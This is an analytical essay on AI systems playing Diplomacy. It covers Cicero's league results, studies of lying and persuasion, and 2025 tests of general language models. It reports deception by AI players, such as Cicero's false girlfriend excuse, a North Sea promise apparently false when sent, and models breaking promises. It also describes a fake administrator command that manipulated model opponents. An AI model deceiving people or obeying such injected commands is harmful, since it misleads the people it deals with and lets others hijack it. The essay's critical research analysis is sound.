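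Cicero's rank depends on which players are included. The first two rows of the table come from counting the players listed in the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*.

| Players included | Cicero's place |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the 40 games | 10th of 83 |
| Those who played more than one game | 4th of 46 |
| Those who played at least five games | 2nd of 19 |
| Participants in an eight-game tournament | 1st of 21 |

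The claim that Cicero finished in the top 10% refers to the second row, which leaves out people who played only once. Leaving them out is reasonable because their averages come from a single result. Of the nine people who scored higher than Cicero, six had played only once, and one good game was enough for an average of 49%. Another 13 people scored zero in their only game.

Cicero's tournament result adds little to its other results. The tournament was part of the league, so it wasn't a separate test. Participants could play up to six games, and the organizers ranked them by the average of their best three, which favors people who play often. Someone who scores 40%, 30%, 20%, 5%, 0% and 0% averages 15.8%, barely more than an equal share, but gets 30% under this rule, while someone with the same average over only three games gets 15.8%. The tournament's eight games had 56 seats, and the six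 participants who played at least five games took 30 or more of them. That left at most 26 seats for the other 15 participants, fewer than two each on average, so Cicero probably had only a handful of serious rivals for first place.

### How strong were the opponents?

The published results list each opponent's average score and number of games, but no rating from outside the trial. A program could score 25.8% by beating beginners and losing to everyone else. The number of games each opponent played allows a rough check, because regular league players are likely to be better than people who try it once.

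| Opponents | People | Seats filled | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played five or more games | 18 | 129 | 14.4% |
| Played two to four games | 27 | 74 | 9.6% |
| Played one game | 37 | 37 | 10.7% |

The regulars did better than the others, as expected, and filled more than half of the opposing seats, about three per game. Cicero's average was still 1.8 times theirs, so playing against beginners raised its score but doesn't fully explain it. Separating regulars from other players is an imperfect way to measure skill, since people who do well may be more likely to come back. Even among the regulars, averages ranged from 2.7% over seven games to 35.1% over 11.

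The player with 35.1% is the only regular who finished above Cicero. By the same estimate as before, an average over 11 games has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so chance alone would often produce a gap about as large as the nine points between this player and Cicero. The player was also the best of 18, and the top score in any group is usually partly due to luck. The trial therefore doesn't show which of the two was stronger.

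The ranking also tilts slightly toward Cicero because Cicero never had to play against itself. Every person on the list faced Cicero and five other people, while Cicero faced six people. Suppose a person was exactly as strong as Cicero, so that each of them scored 2.09 times as much as each of the other five players at the table. The five would then average

$$\frac{1}{2\times 2.09+5}\approx 10.9\%$$

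and the two strong players about 22.8% each. So a person whose average was three points below Cicero's may have played just as well. One regular averaged 24.5% over six games and ranks just below Cicero among the 19, but by this reckoning did slightly better. For Cicero, the team ranked players by their raw averages, not by the adjusted Elo ratings it had used for Diplodocus.

On this evidence, Cicero was clearly better than the average player in the league. It plausibly matched experts too, but the evidence for that is weaker. It held its own against the league's most regular players, some of whom may have been experts, but the trial had no group of known experts for comparison. The results don't support a claim of superhuman play. According to *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, the editor's summary in *Science* stated that AI had "mastered" Diplomacy, which is a much stronger claim than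 40 blitz games can support. The forum post *On the Diplomacy AI* described the achievement more carefully as human-level play in anonymous online blitz games with full communication.

### Playing without a name

Players couldn't see one another's usernames during a game. webDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some kinds of game include AI players, but nobody told Cicero's opponents that a program was in their game. After the trial, the researchers told everyone who had played against Cicero, asked permission to publish their conversations and offered them ways to get in touch.

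The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human. According to the supplementary materials, they also expected that players who knew about the program would try to identify it and then favor it or refuse to work with it. This concern is reasonable because Diplomacy players need one another's help to do well.

No message during the 40 games suggested that anyone thought they were playing with an AI. In a chat after one game, a player said they suspected that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the other players in the league did not follow up. The lack of accusations during the games is some evidence that nobody detected Cicero, since a player who did would have had a good reason to warn the others and lead an attack on it. But the researchers did not ask players during the games whether they suspected anyone, and players who weren't expecting a machine had little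 reason to look for one.

Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that players missed Cicero's mistakes because they had little time and because people sometimes make similar mistakes. Cicero probably made quite a few. If nonsense got past the filter at the same 6% rate as in the tuning sample, Cicero would have sent about eight such messages per game, unless its other filters caught them. Many would have been small errors, such as a miscounted unit, and a person with five minutes to talk to six other players and enter orders might well have taken them for typing mistakes.

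The team had also tried to make Cicero sound like a person. For Cicero's opening message in each game, they gave the language model sample messages written by Diplomacy experts so that it would imitate their style. Reviewers compared 121 pairs of messages and preferred the ones written with these samples 73% of the time. The model that decided when Cicero sent messages also helped it pass as a person, since unnatural timing could have revealed that it was an AI.

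The rules meant to keep Cicero from inventing a personal life did not always work. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead people, describes a message in which Cicero presented itself to a human player as having a girlfriend, and argues that this may have increased the player's trust. If so, the lie may have improved Cicero's score as well as helping it pass as human, although one message isn't enough to measure by how much.

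Hidden names also kept players from building reputations. The 82 people played an average of about three games each with Cicero, and two of them played 11, but during a game they could not know that they had met this opponent before. A player whose ally broke a promise in one game could not recognize that ally in the next and refuse to trust them, as players can in a club or on the tournament circuit. Reputation could have hurt Cicero, which was ready to drop a promise for a very small gain. It could also have helped, because Cicero's messages usually matched its plans when it sent them, and players might have come to value that. The trial cannot show which effect would be larger.

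### Would people have beaten a program they knew about?

Kokotajlo, whose 2021 scenario had put expert-level Diplomacy in 2025, later questioned whether Cicero's result fully counted. In an interview with Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he called the result "kind of cheating" because Cicero was only as good as people who didn't know they were facing an AI. As he recalled, the team kept Cicero anonymous because its tests suggested that people who knew it was an AI could manipulate it into giving up everything it had.

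In its published explanation, the team does not mention finding that people could talk Cicero into surrendering its position. Kokotajlo may have been thinking of the imitation model, which players could mislead with false thanks, but the supplementary materials state that Cicero's planning removed this weakness. His memory of the reason therefore doesn't match the record, though he could still be right that informed opponents would have done better.

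There is a good argument that they would have, and it doesn't depend on tricking the language model. Suppose Cicero is playing France, and England is considering breaking their alliance to take Brest. A human France might be angry enough to spend the rest of the game attacking England, even if this ruined its own chances. In an anonymous game, England has to allow for that, which helps protect Cicero. But Cicero chooses the orders with the highest predicted score, so it would fight England only if doing so improved its expected result. If England knew it was playing against Cicero, it could wait until France was busy elsewhere and take Brest without much fear of revenge.

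Cicero's planning method also assumes that the other players don't know what sort of player it is, so it predicts their moves as if they had to guess how closely it follows human habits. That assumption was true in the league, but it would have been false if the organizers had announced which player was Cicero. The team might then have needed to change Cicero's settings to give it a fair chance. Repeating the trial with only an announcement added would therefore test Cicero outside the conditions it was built for.

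A trial in which players were warned about the program would still have been informative. The blog post *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022) suggested running one on the day Cicero was announced. Players might gang up on the program because they thought it weak or dangerously strong, or compete for its help because it saw opportunities they had missed. The post also proposed rewarding players who identified the program. Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, had told the post's writer that in games within the team, spotting it was sometimes surprisingly hard even for people who knew what clues to look for.

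The team had already tested Diplodocus with people who knew that one of the players was a program but not which one. The same arrangement would have been a harder test for Cicero, because conversation gives people more ways to find the program and organize against it.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a later study, came close to this design. It ran about two dozen games between people and Cicero and asked the people to mark which players they thought were AI. They therefore knew that programs might be playing, and they could identify Cicero reliably. Cicero still won nearly every game, including games against top players.

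This is substantial evidence against the strong version of Kokotajlo's claim, that Cicero's strength depends on people not knowing what it is. It also makes expert-level play in short games more believable than the 2022 trial alone did. But it weakens the claim that Cicero could pass as human, which now seems to hold only for people who had no particular reason to look for a program.

The later games don't show that Cicero was hard to exploit, because people who recognize a program during a game still have to find its weaknesses while playing. Nobody appears to have published a test of Cicero like the earlier ones of SearchBot and DORA, in which experts knew which program they were facing and could play it repeatedly to look for weaknesses. Meta AI released videos of Cicero playing with experts, but these were demonstrations and didn't include scores from a series of games.

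### Five minutes a turn

The short negotiation periods are the hardest limit to correct for, because all 40 games had them. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that slower formats could be more difficult, since people negotiate in more detail when they have time, but left such games to future work. The later study didn't test slower games either. Its games took a little over 200 hours of human playing time in total, or eight to nine hours per game, split among all the human players, so nobody negotiated for days.

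Cicero would probably have had trouble in a slow game, partly because its language model could process at most 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 English words. That limit covered the board, the recent orders and the plan as well as the conversation. This may be enough for most of what matters in a blitz game, where messages are short. A correspondence game can produce far more text, and Cicero would have lost track of parts of it, perhaps including a promise that its ally still remembered.

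With a day per turn, Cicero could also have written more candidate messages before choosing one and used its planner for later turns as well as the current one, which the team had avoided to save computing time. Its language model took the length of the negotiation period as an input, so it had some basis for writing differently in slower games. The people would have had more time than in blitz to reread an odd message and ask what it meant. Without a trial, it is hard to say which side would have gained more.

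## Studies of persuasion and lying in Diplomacy messages

Cicero's league score does not show whether it won by negotiating well or by choosing good moves. To separate the two, researchers need to know what players planned before they talked, whether they meant what they said, and what they ordered. Ordinary game records contain only the messages and the orders. Two studies also had people mark their own lies as they played. The earlier study recorded games among people, which gives a baseline for judging Cicero. In the later one, people and Cicero played in the same games.

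### How often people lie, and how often they get away with it

Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, collected 17,289 private messages from 12 full-press games among players ranging from beginners to top-ranked tournament players. A game could last a month, so the players had far more time to talk than blitz players do. A program held each message until the sender marked it as truthful or a lie, and the recipient then marked whether they believed it. The researchers defined a lie as saying something you know to be false to deceive the listener, and a long message counted as a lie if any part of it was one.

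Players lied much less than the game's reputation suggests. In the nine games the researchers used to train their detection models, senders marked 591 of 13,132 messages as lies, or 4.5%. They had little reason to hide their lies from the researchers, who paid a $10 bonus to the player who told the most lies that others believed.

Recipients suspected about as many messages as senders marked, but mostly the wrong ones. In the two games set aside for testing, senders marked 207 of 2,475 messages as lies, and recipients caught 42 of them, or 20%. The paper also states that people spot 88.3% of lies, but that figure appears to be the share of all messages, true and false, that recipients judged correctly. If so, they made about 290 mistakes, missing 165 lies and doubting about 125 true messages. The F1 score, a common measure of detection that penalizes both kinds of mistake, would then be

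$$F_1=\frac{2\times 42}{2\times 42+165+125}\approx 0.225$$

which matches the score that Peskov and colleagues report for people. A player who believed everything would have judged 91.6% of the messages correctly and caught no lies at all.

The researchers' best model used the earlier conversation and the two players' relative strength. It caught 38 of the 207 lies, almost as many as people did, but the recipients had caught only ten of those 38. Unlike the model, people could check a story with a third player. Long apologies and promises of lasting alliance fooled the model less easily than they fooled people. Both the model and people were better at catching lies when the liar mentioned specific moves.

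Later work has tried to improve detection using the same 12 games. *PU-Lie* (2025) compares seven models. The best one treats messages not known to be lies as a mixture of truths and lies. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) focuses on deceptive proposals about moves and uses Cicero's estimates of how good a position is to help identify them. Such lies make up less than 1.7% of the messages, so even if a detector caught every one and wrongly flagged only 5% of the other messages, about three out of four of its alarms would be false. Because both studies reuse the 2020 games, they add no new evidence about how often people lie.

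### Twenty-four games with people and Cicero

Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran the later study, *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. Each of its 24 games had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. People filled 69 seats in total, and Cicero filled 99. The human players came from Diplomacy forums and earned at least $70 for a game of about three hours. They had ten minutes per turn, twice as long as in Cicero's league, and knew they would be playing against a program.

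Before each round of negotiation, people entered the orders they planned to give. They then marked the messages they sent as truthful, neutral or lies, and the messages they received as truthful or lies. Cicero plans its orders before it writes a message, so the researchers logged those plans.

To compare words with moves on a large scale, they also needed a program that could find the moves in an English sentence. Annotators translated 8,878 passages from the 2020 games into a formal notation for meaning, and the researchers trained a model on the results. About half of the passages mentioned no move at all. With the model's translations, the researchers could define two events precisely:

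- A broken commitment occurs when a player says they will make a move, or agrees to make it, and their final orders don't include it.
- Successful persuasion occurs when a player suggests a move that the recipient had not planned, and the recipient then orders it.

For example, if Germany planned to enter the North Sea but moves to Sweden after England suggests that move, England has persuaded Germany. The table shows the results for conversations that involved at least one person.

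| | Cicero to people | People to Cicero | People to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 6,960 | 5,151 | 2,276 |
| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 8.6% | 21.1% |
| Messages with a detected broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Messages the sender marked as lies | – | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Messages the recipient suspected | 14.4% | – | 7.1% |

The figures for marked lies differ from those in the paper, which divides both counts by all the messages that people sent. That gives 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to other people, a sixfold difference. Dividing the two counts by the number of messages sent to Cicero and to other people, respectively, is fairer, and shows that people lied to Cicero between two and three times as often as they lied to one another.

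### Moves or messages?

A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Because Cicero held 59% of the seats, it would have won about 14 games if it had been no better than the people. The final supply center counts are more informative. Giving each country equal weight, Cicero averaged 6.0 centers and people averaged 3.3. The gap was widest for Austria, where Cicero averaged 7.9 centers and people averaged 1.0. It was very small for Italy, at 4.1 to 3.9.

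The wins support the conclusion that Cicero usually outplayed these people in short games. Wongkamjan and colleagues go further than the result supports when they take the wins as a strong sign that Cicero's strategy is superhuman. The people had to label messages and enter their plans while the clock ran, and most of their opponents were copies of a single program.

Cicero and human players each tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but humans were twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other humans. This suggests that Cicero did not win by being unusually persuasive.

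However, this measure counts only changes to particular orders, so it misses cases where a player persuades a neighbor to leave a border alone for several years, which may be the most valuable thing a good negotiator does. It is also a rate per message. Cicero sent about 205 messages per game, while a human player sent about 107, so the gap in plans changed over a whole game was probably smaller. Finally, players may have ignored good suggestions because they thought a program had sent them.

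The researchers also tested how Cicero does without meaningful messages. In their 180 games among copies of Cicero, three of the seven players could send messages and the other four could not. The three wrote ordinary English in a third of the games, conveyed only information about moves in another third, and sent random messages from old human games in the rest. Neither ordinary English nor move information gave a measurable advantage over random messages. Move information did better of the two, with an estimated gain of 0.2 supply centers (95% range −0.5 to 0.9).

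*Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), a USC Viterbi news article, presents this result as a sign that negotiation skill contributes little to Cicero's success. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, calls what Cicero says over a game "garbage" that doesn't reflect what it is doing. But the games without language included no people, and copies of Cicero changed their orders in response to only 7.0% of one another's attempts at persuasion. The paper describes a plan for five to ten games in which Cicero could tell people only about moves. Those games would have been a much better test, but the paper gives no results for them.

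Cicero's success probably came more from its moves than from its messages, since it finished well ahead of human players while being worse at persuading them. Its messages did help somewhat, because conversation increased the number of supports it coordinated with people in the 2022 league. They may have needed to be only good enough to keep neighbors cooperating while the planner chose the moves.

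### Suspicion and recognition

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected one another, although the researchers' detector found fewer broken commitments in Cicero's messages than in theirs. Their suspicions were poor evidence of lying, since the senders had marked as lies only five of the 162 messages from other people that they suspected.

The detector makes many mistakes too. In a sample of about 4,800 messages, experts found 28 deceptive ones. The detector caught 20 of them and raised 19 false alarms, so roughly half of its positive results were wrong. If false alarms were equally common in messages from people and from Cicero, removing them would widen the gap in Cicero's favor. The detector also misses lies people often tell about relationships, such as false offers of alliance. The absolute rates in the table are therefore unreliable, but the finding that Cicero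 broke fewer commitments per message is reasonably safe.

The evidence that people could recognize Cicero is weaker than it first appears. Players guessed which opponents were programs, and their average F-score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. But at a table with three people, four of each person's six opponents were copies of Cicero. If the score measures success in picking out Cicero, a player who simply marked all six as programs would get

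$$\frac{2\times 4}{2\times 4+2}=0.8$$

Players were unsure whether they could identify all the AIs. Of 42 survey responses, 29% agreed that they could and 33% disagreed.

People's behavior is stronger evidence that many of them could tell which players were programs. They lied to Cicero much more often than to one another and were much more suspicious of it, which is hard to explain otherwise. The researchers think people lied to Cicero because they believed it would not hold a grudge. If so, some players had already found the weakness that an informed opponent would be expected to exploit, but Cicero still won most of the games.

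### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to, and Meta AI presented honesty as one of Cicero's strengths. The survey *AI Deception*, by Peter Park and colleagues, calls Cicero "an expert liar." Park's team collected examples from transcripts of Cicero's games. They distinguish promises that were dishonest when Cicero made them from promises it later failed to keep. The table applies that distinction to their four main cases.

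| What Cicero did | False when sent, or changed later? |
|---|---|
| As France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England there | Apparently false when sent |
| As France, it agreed with England on a demilitarized zone, then proposed to Germany that they attack England | Consistent with a later change of plan |
| As Austria, it made a non-aggression agreement with Russia, then attacked | Consistent with a later change of plan |
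| After a ten-minute breakdown, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend | False when sent, but not a promise |

The North Sea case is the strongest evidence against the Cicero team's defense that the program only changed its plans later. Cicero had settled on the attack before it promised to help England if someone attacked, and once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that they were ready. The transcript doesn't show the plan behind each message, so Cicero could have switched to defending England and then back again. But a simpler explanation is that its honesty controls tied messages to a list of orders, which didn't include conditional promises like this one.

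Those controls also do not cover the girlfriend message. Cicero's plans did not include personal matters, so the message could not contradict them. The language model produced the kind of excuse a person might give. The message was plainly false, but it is not evidence that Cicero plans its lies.

In the Austrian case, the human playing Russia asked why Cicero had attacked. Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take easy gains in Turkey and then betray it. That may have been accurate, since Cicero predicts other players' moves. But its language model had also learned from records of human games how players excuse a betrayal, and the reply alone doesn't show whether it came from a prediction or from imitating those excuses.

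Part of the disagreement is over the word "deception." *AI Deception* defines it as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than telling the truth. By that definition, a program can deceive without intending to, and a pattern of sincere but broken promises could count. Meta's defense concerns what Cicero intended when it sent a message. After the announcement, Branwen suggested that parts that are honest on their own might combine into a deceptive whole. If a program chooses among truthful messages partly by their expected results, it may come to favor the ones that lead to advantageous betrayals. Cicero did filter messages by their strategic value, but nobody appears to have tested whether the filter had this effect.

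Like Cicero, people sometimes change plans without warning an ally, breaking promises they meant when they made them. In four of Wongkamjan's games, experts labeled 16 messages from human players as deceptive, but the senders had marked 13 of those as truthful. In one game, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as truthful and then moved in. The sample is small, and players may be lenient in judging their own honesty.

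The examples in *AI Deception* prove that Cicero sometimes misled people. They also make it hard to defend the claim by Mike Lewis, one of its developers, that it would "never intentionally backstab." Park and colleagues don't report how many promises they checked, so we can't tell from their examples how often Cicero misled people. In the 24 later games, Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did. It is fair to call Cicero "largely honest" by the standards of Diplomacy players, but nobody has measured the skill at lying that "expert liar" suggests.

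### Why strong players lie sparingly

Andrew Goff, the expert player on the Cicero team, says he came to rely more on relationships as he matured. A double-cross might gain a player one more fleet, but once the others know, that player will struggle to form useful alliances. Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, agrees that most elite players avoid lying and says they instead "pick their moments to be ruthless." Reputations follow players from one tournament to the next, she says, and even the best tactician can't win if nobody will work with them.

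In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Goff argues that a player can often be honest even about an attack without much harm. The victim has no reason to believe an attacker who reveals their exact moves, and may suspect a bluff or a double bluff. Admitting to an attack also makes the player more believable when they later say they won't attack. Goff says Cicero, too, performed better when it didn't lie, and that its language model had to overcome all the lying in its training data. Bakhtin and colleagues did not publish a comparison with a version of Cicero that lied on purpose, so the claim about its performance rests on Goff's account of the team's work.

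These experts either helped build Cicero or represent the hobby, so they have some interest in making the game sound respectable. But the 2020 data support their view. Players marked more than 95% of their messages as truthful, even in month-long games with a bonus for successful lies. In one game, an ambitious Russia broke two promises in a row. The other players took its excuses and apologies for more lies, and it was soon defeated.

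Rare lies can still decide a game. In another of the 2020 games, Italy persuaded England to betray Germany, then turned on England. When the remaining players united against Italy, it told each of them that it would accept a five-way draw, and they believed it despite its record. Italy used the time to eliminate Austria. Lies like these work because most messages are true. Some top players also deceive without saying anything false, by leaving things out or letting a neighbor draw the wrong conclusion, and counts of outright lies may miss this.

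The evidence therefore indicates that players can win at Diplomacy without being master liars, contrary to popular belief. They need others to trust them long enough to benefit, and they need to recognize when an alliance is no longer useful. Cicero could do much of this with mostly truthful messages and a planner that dropped agreements when better moves appeared. Nolen's point about reputation doesn't explain Cicero's success, because the 2022 league games were anonymous.

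## General-purpose language models playing Diplomacy

Cicero depended on human game records, a separate planner and message filters. By 2025, general-purpose language models could play a full-press game through to the end without special training for it. Some clearly play better than others. But nobody appears to have published a scored series of games in which such a model faced people, so the evidence on how they compare with humans is indirect.

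### Turning the board into text

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test, which they report in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. They built a harness, software that describes the position to each language model in text, asks for messages and moves, passes on the messages and turns the model's answers into legal orders. The harness runs on a game engine by Philip Paquette, who also led the DipNet study. The engine keeps the official board and settles each turn.

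The harness describes the surroundings of each unit so that the model doesn't have to reconstruct the map from a list of units. For an Italian army in Venice, for example, it lists the neighboring territories and who holds them, the nearest foreign units and the route to each, and the nearest supply centers that Italy doesn't own. The prompt also contains the results of earlier turns, the model's current goals, and the model's label for each other power (Enemy, Unfriendly, Neutral, Friendly or Ally).

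The models negotiate in rounds. They all write at the same time, and each can address one player, several or everyone. The main experiment allowed three rounds per turn. Negotiating in rounds is closer to exchanging letters than to the live chat of a blitz game, where a player has to decide when to write and can press a neighbor for a quick answer.

A language model has no record of earlier requests except what the harness includes in the next prompt. After the players exchange messages, each model writes a summary of what they agreed, which moves it has promised, and whether it intends to make them. Its instructions include a warning that it won't see the full negotiation log when it chooses its orders, so a promise it leaves out may be lost. The harness also keeps a private diary for each model and includes recent entries in later prompts. Researchers can compare the diary with what the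 model told its neighbors, although the intention a model writes down may not be what produced its orders.

When the model chooses orders, the harness gives it a list of its units' legal moves and the ways those units can support one another. The list leaves out support for other players' units, which the model has to work out from the map. If an answer takes more than 30 seconds, can't be read or contains an illegal order, the harness prompts the model again, and if that fails it orders the unit to hold. Even with the legal moves listed, the models gave invalid orders 6% to 14% of the time. Most made more mistakes as they gained units, but OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro hardly did.

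### How the models scored

In the main experiment, the tested model always played France. Six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters from the French company Mistral AI, played the other countries. Each tested model played 20 games, which stopped at the end of 1925 unless someone won sooner. Duffy and colleagues did not use sum-of-squares scoring. Their game score is

$$Y_{\text{alive}} + SC + \mathbf{1}_{\text{winner}}\,(Y_{\max}-Y_{\text{win}})$$

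where $Y_{\text{alive}}$ is the year in which the player was eliminated, or the final year if it never was, $SC$ is its supply-center count at that point, and the last term rewards a winner for winning early. The published scores make sense only if the years count from 1900. A player that reaches 1925 with ten centers then scores 25 + 10 = 35, and one eliminated in 1910 scores 10. A player that wins with 18 centers in 1915 scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

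The table also gives each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one.

| Model | Developer | Diplomacy score | Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
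| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| Command A | Cohere | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | OpenAI | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3 30B | Alibaba | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral AI | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Google | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

The margins appear to be 95% confidence intervals. The researchers report that a gap as large as the one between o3 and Kimi K2 would arise by chance 79% of the time if the two were equally good, which fits 95% intervals but not standard errors. If so, 20 games are too few to rank the top six, since o3 leads Llama 3.3 by 3.1 points and the margin on that difference is about 4.0. Llama 3.3 leads Command A by 5.3 points with a margin of about 2.8, so the difference between the stronger and weaker groups is real.

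A player that always survived with an equal share of the 34 supply centers (4.9) would score 29.9. Gemma 3, at the bottom of the table, scored about that against six Devstral-Smalls.

Duffy and colleagues conclude that larger models play better. The three models whose names give a size of 30 billion parameters or fewer all scored below 32, which supports this conclusion. But Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, did at least as well as a Qwen3 model with 235 billion, and OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of several others. Diplomacy scores are also only loosely related to general ability, as measured by Arena ratings. The correlation is 0.65, so Arena ratings account for about 42% of the variation in Diplomacy scores. With only 12 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

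The researchers also noticed that the other players stayed on better terms with o3 than with Kimi K2, even when o3 had a large army. They suspected that these good relations held o3 back by making it reluctant to take territory from its allies. With conversation, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant. When they repeated the experiment without conversation, o3 won by 3.1 points, a statistically significant lead.

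That isn't enough to show that conversation held o3 back. The reported probabilities imply standard errors of about 1.3 points for the lead without conversation and 2.5 for the lead with it. The lead grew by 2.45 points, and the standard error of that change is

$$\sqrt{1.3^2+2.5^2}\approx 2.8$$

so a change this large could easily be luck. The explanation is plausible, but testing it properly would take several times as many games.

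### How much the instructions matter

Under the original instructions, the weaker models mostly ordered their units to hold, which captures no new territory. Mistral Small did so 58.9% of the time. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times. Holds fell to 45.8% when they told the model to support its own attacks first, and to 40.8% when they added that nearly every hold wastes a turn. The last version told the model that holding gave it no chance of winning and called its units "conquistadors, not castle guards," which reduced holds to 24.1%.

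The change affected results as well as style. Devstral-Small, one of the weaker models, won three of ten games as France with the original instructions and nine of ten with the most aggressive ones. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. A ranking made with one set of instructions therefore partly reflects how well each model responds to those few paragraphs of advice, and a different set might change the order.

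To test smaller changes, the researchers replayed one turn from a game between 30 and 120 times, with Devstral-Small playing all seven countries. This used about one-eightieth of the text that full games would have needed. Repeating the list of legal moves made more of the model's orders succeed. Leaving out the record of earlier orders also helped, because those orders tended to influence the model. However, that record also shows who kept their word, so leaving it out removes information that matters in a game about trust.

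A third change explained how support works and gave 12 examples. It helped overall and improved ordinary moves, but support orders hardly improved. A model can therefore make a persuasive offer of support and then unintentionally fail to provide it by giving the wrong order.

The researchers used simpler instructions for the main experiment to avoid biasing the models' behavior, but they still told each model to expand aggressively, avoid passive holds, and accept nothing less than 18 supply centers. Good human players often aim for less. When a model broke an alliance in these games, it was at least partly following its instructions.

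### Threats and broken promises

Duffy and colleagues used a small program trained to recognize emotion in text to measure how aggressive four of the models sounded, with 20 games for each. Qwen3's messages grew more aggressive during the game. Kimi K2's started high and leveled off in the middle of the game, while those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small stayed low throughout. For three of the four models, aggression rose as relations with the other powers got worse. Because the program scores emotional wording, it can miss threats made in calm language.

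Two games involving Kimi K2 illustrate the numbers. In one, Kimi K2 played France and told Italy, played by Devstral-Small, to pull back two armies or face an invasion. Italy did everything France demanded, but France invaded about a year and a half later. The only reason Kimi K2 gave in its diary was that an army in Tuscany was well placed to take Rome. In the other game, Kimi K2 played Turkey against o3's Russia. Russia demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, and Turkey gave up the city although it could have defended it. Russia then tried to take Ankara as well. Before Turkey was eliminated, Kimi K2 agreed to disband its fleet and passed on information about Italy's plans as a parting gift.

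The researchers take this contrast as a sign that Kimi K2 judges the strength of its opponents and adapts its behavior. But Kimi K2 also held the stronger position as France and was under attack as Turkey, and almost any player makes more threats from a strong position than from a weak one. A test to separate the two explanations would need to put Kimi K2 in the same position several times and change only the model it faced.

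The study of promises is more systematic and covers eight games for each of the same four models. One copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out the promises France made, and another decided whether France's next orders kept them. Overall, the models broke from 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 51.2% (Kimi K2) of their promises, and the rate depended heavily on what they had promised.

| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay out of a conflict | To attack together | To support |
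|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues call these figures betrayal rates and suggest that the models understand strategic costs and break the promises that would restrict them most. Many of the broken promises of support may instead be mistakes, which would explain the figures at least as well. To keep a promise of support, a model has to give the kind of order the models found hardest. It can keep a promise to stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, and many of these models did nothing with half their units.

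Mistakes don't explain Kimi K2's record on non-aggression as easily, because attacking a neighbor takes a deliberate order. Kimi K2 broke about half its defensive promises, compared with less than a fifth for Gemini. It also made many more promises of joint attacks, which every model usually broke, but that explains little of the difference between the two models' overall rates. With the same mix of promises as Gemini, Kimi K2 would still have broken about 48% of them.

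The judging adds more uncertainty. On 50 messages, three copies of GPT-4o agreed 84% of the time, but they would have agreed about 68% of the time by chance. Because they were copies of one model, they could also all make the same mistake. The broken-promise rates can't be compared with Cicero's rate in the study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, which counted broken commitments as a share of all messages, not of promises.

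### Persuasion in a single round

In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues had a model play Turkey in 1920, when all the other powers considered Turkey an enemy. They told the model that Turkey had four centers left, that the other powers had been allied against it for the whole game, and that its opponents would expect manipulation. Mistral Small played every other country. The model had one turn of negotiation to improve Turkey's standing, and a method counted as successful if it moved another player's label for Turkey away from "Enemy", even slightly.

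The researchers tried six methods: reason, a sincere apology, lies, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, and a fake command. For the fake command, they gave the model playing Turkey a line that looked like an administrator's instruction and told it that the recipient would have to obey. They tested three models as Turkey and ran each method 20 times with each model, for 360 trials in all.

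In the conference version of *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026), the fake command succeeded in 31% of attempts and lies in 11%. The fake command also produced the largest changes in attitude. Apologies and lies worked clearly better than reason, empathy or fairness, whose success rates were too low to distinguish from zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 were the most persuasive models, while GPT-4.1 mini could hardly persuade anyone without the fake command.

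A person would dismiss the fake command, so success with it doesn't show skill at persuading people. Susceptibility to such commands might also be a serious weakness against human players. People who knew that France was a language model could paste in a similar command, and these games don't show how often the stronger models would follow it.

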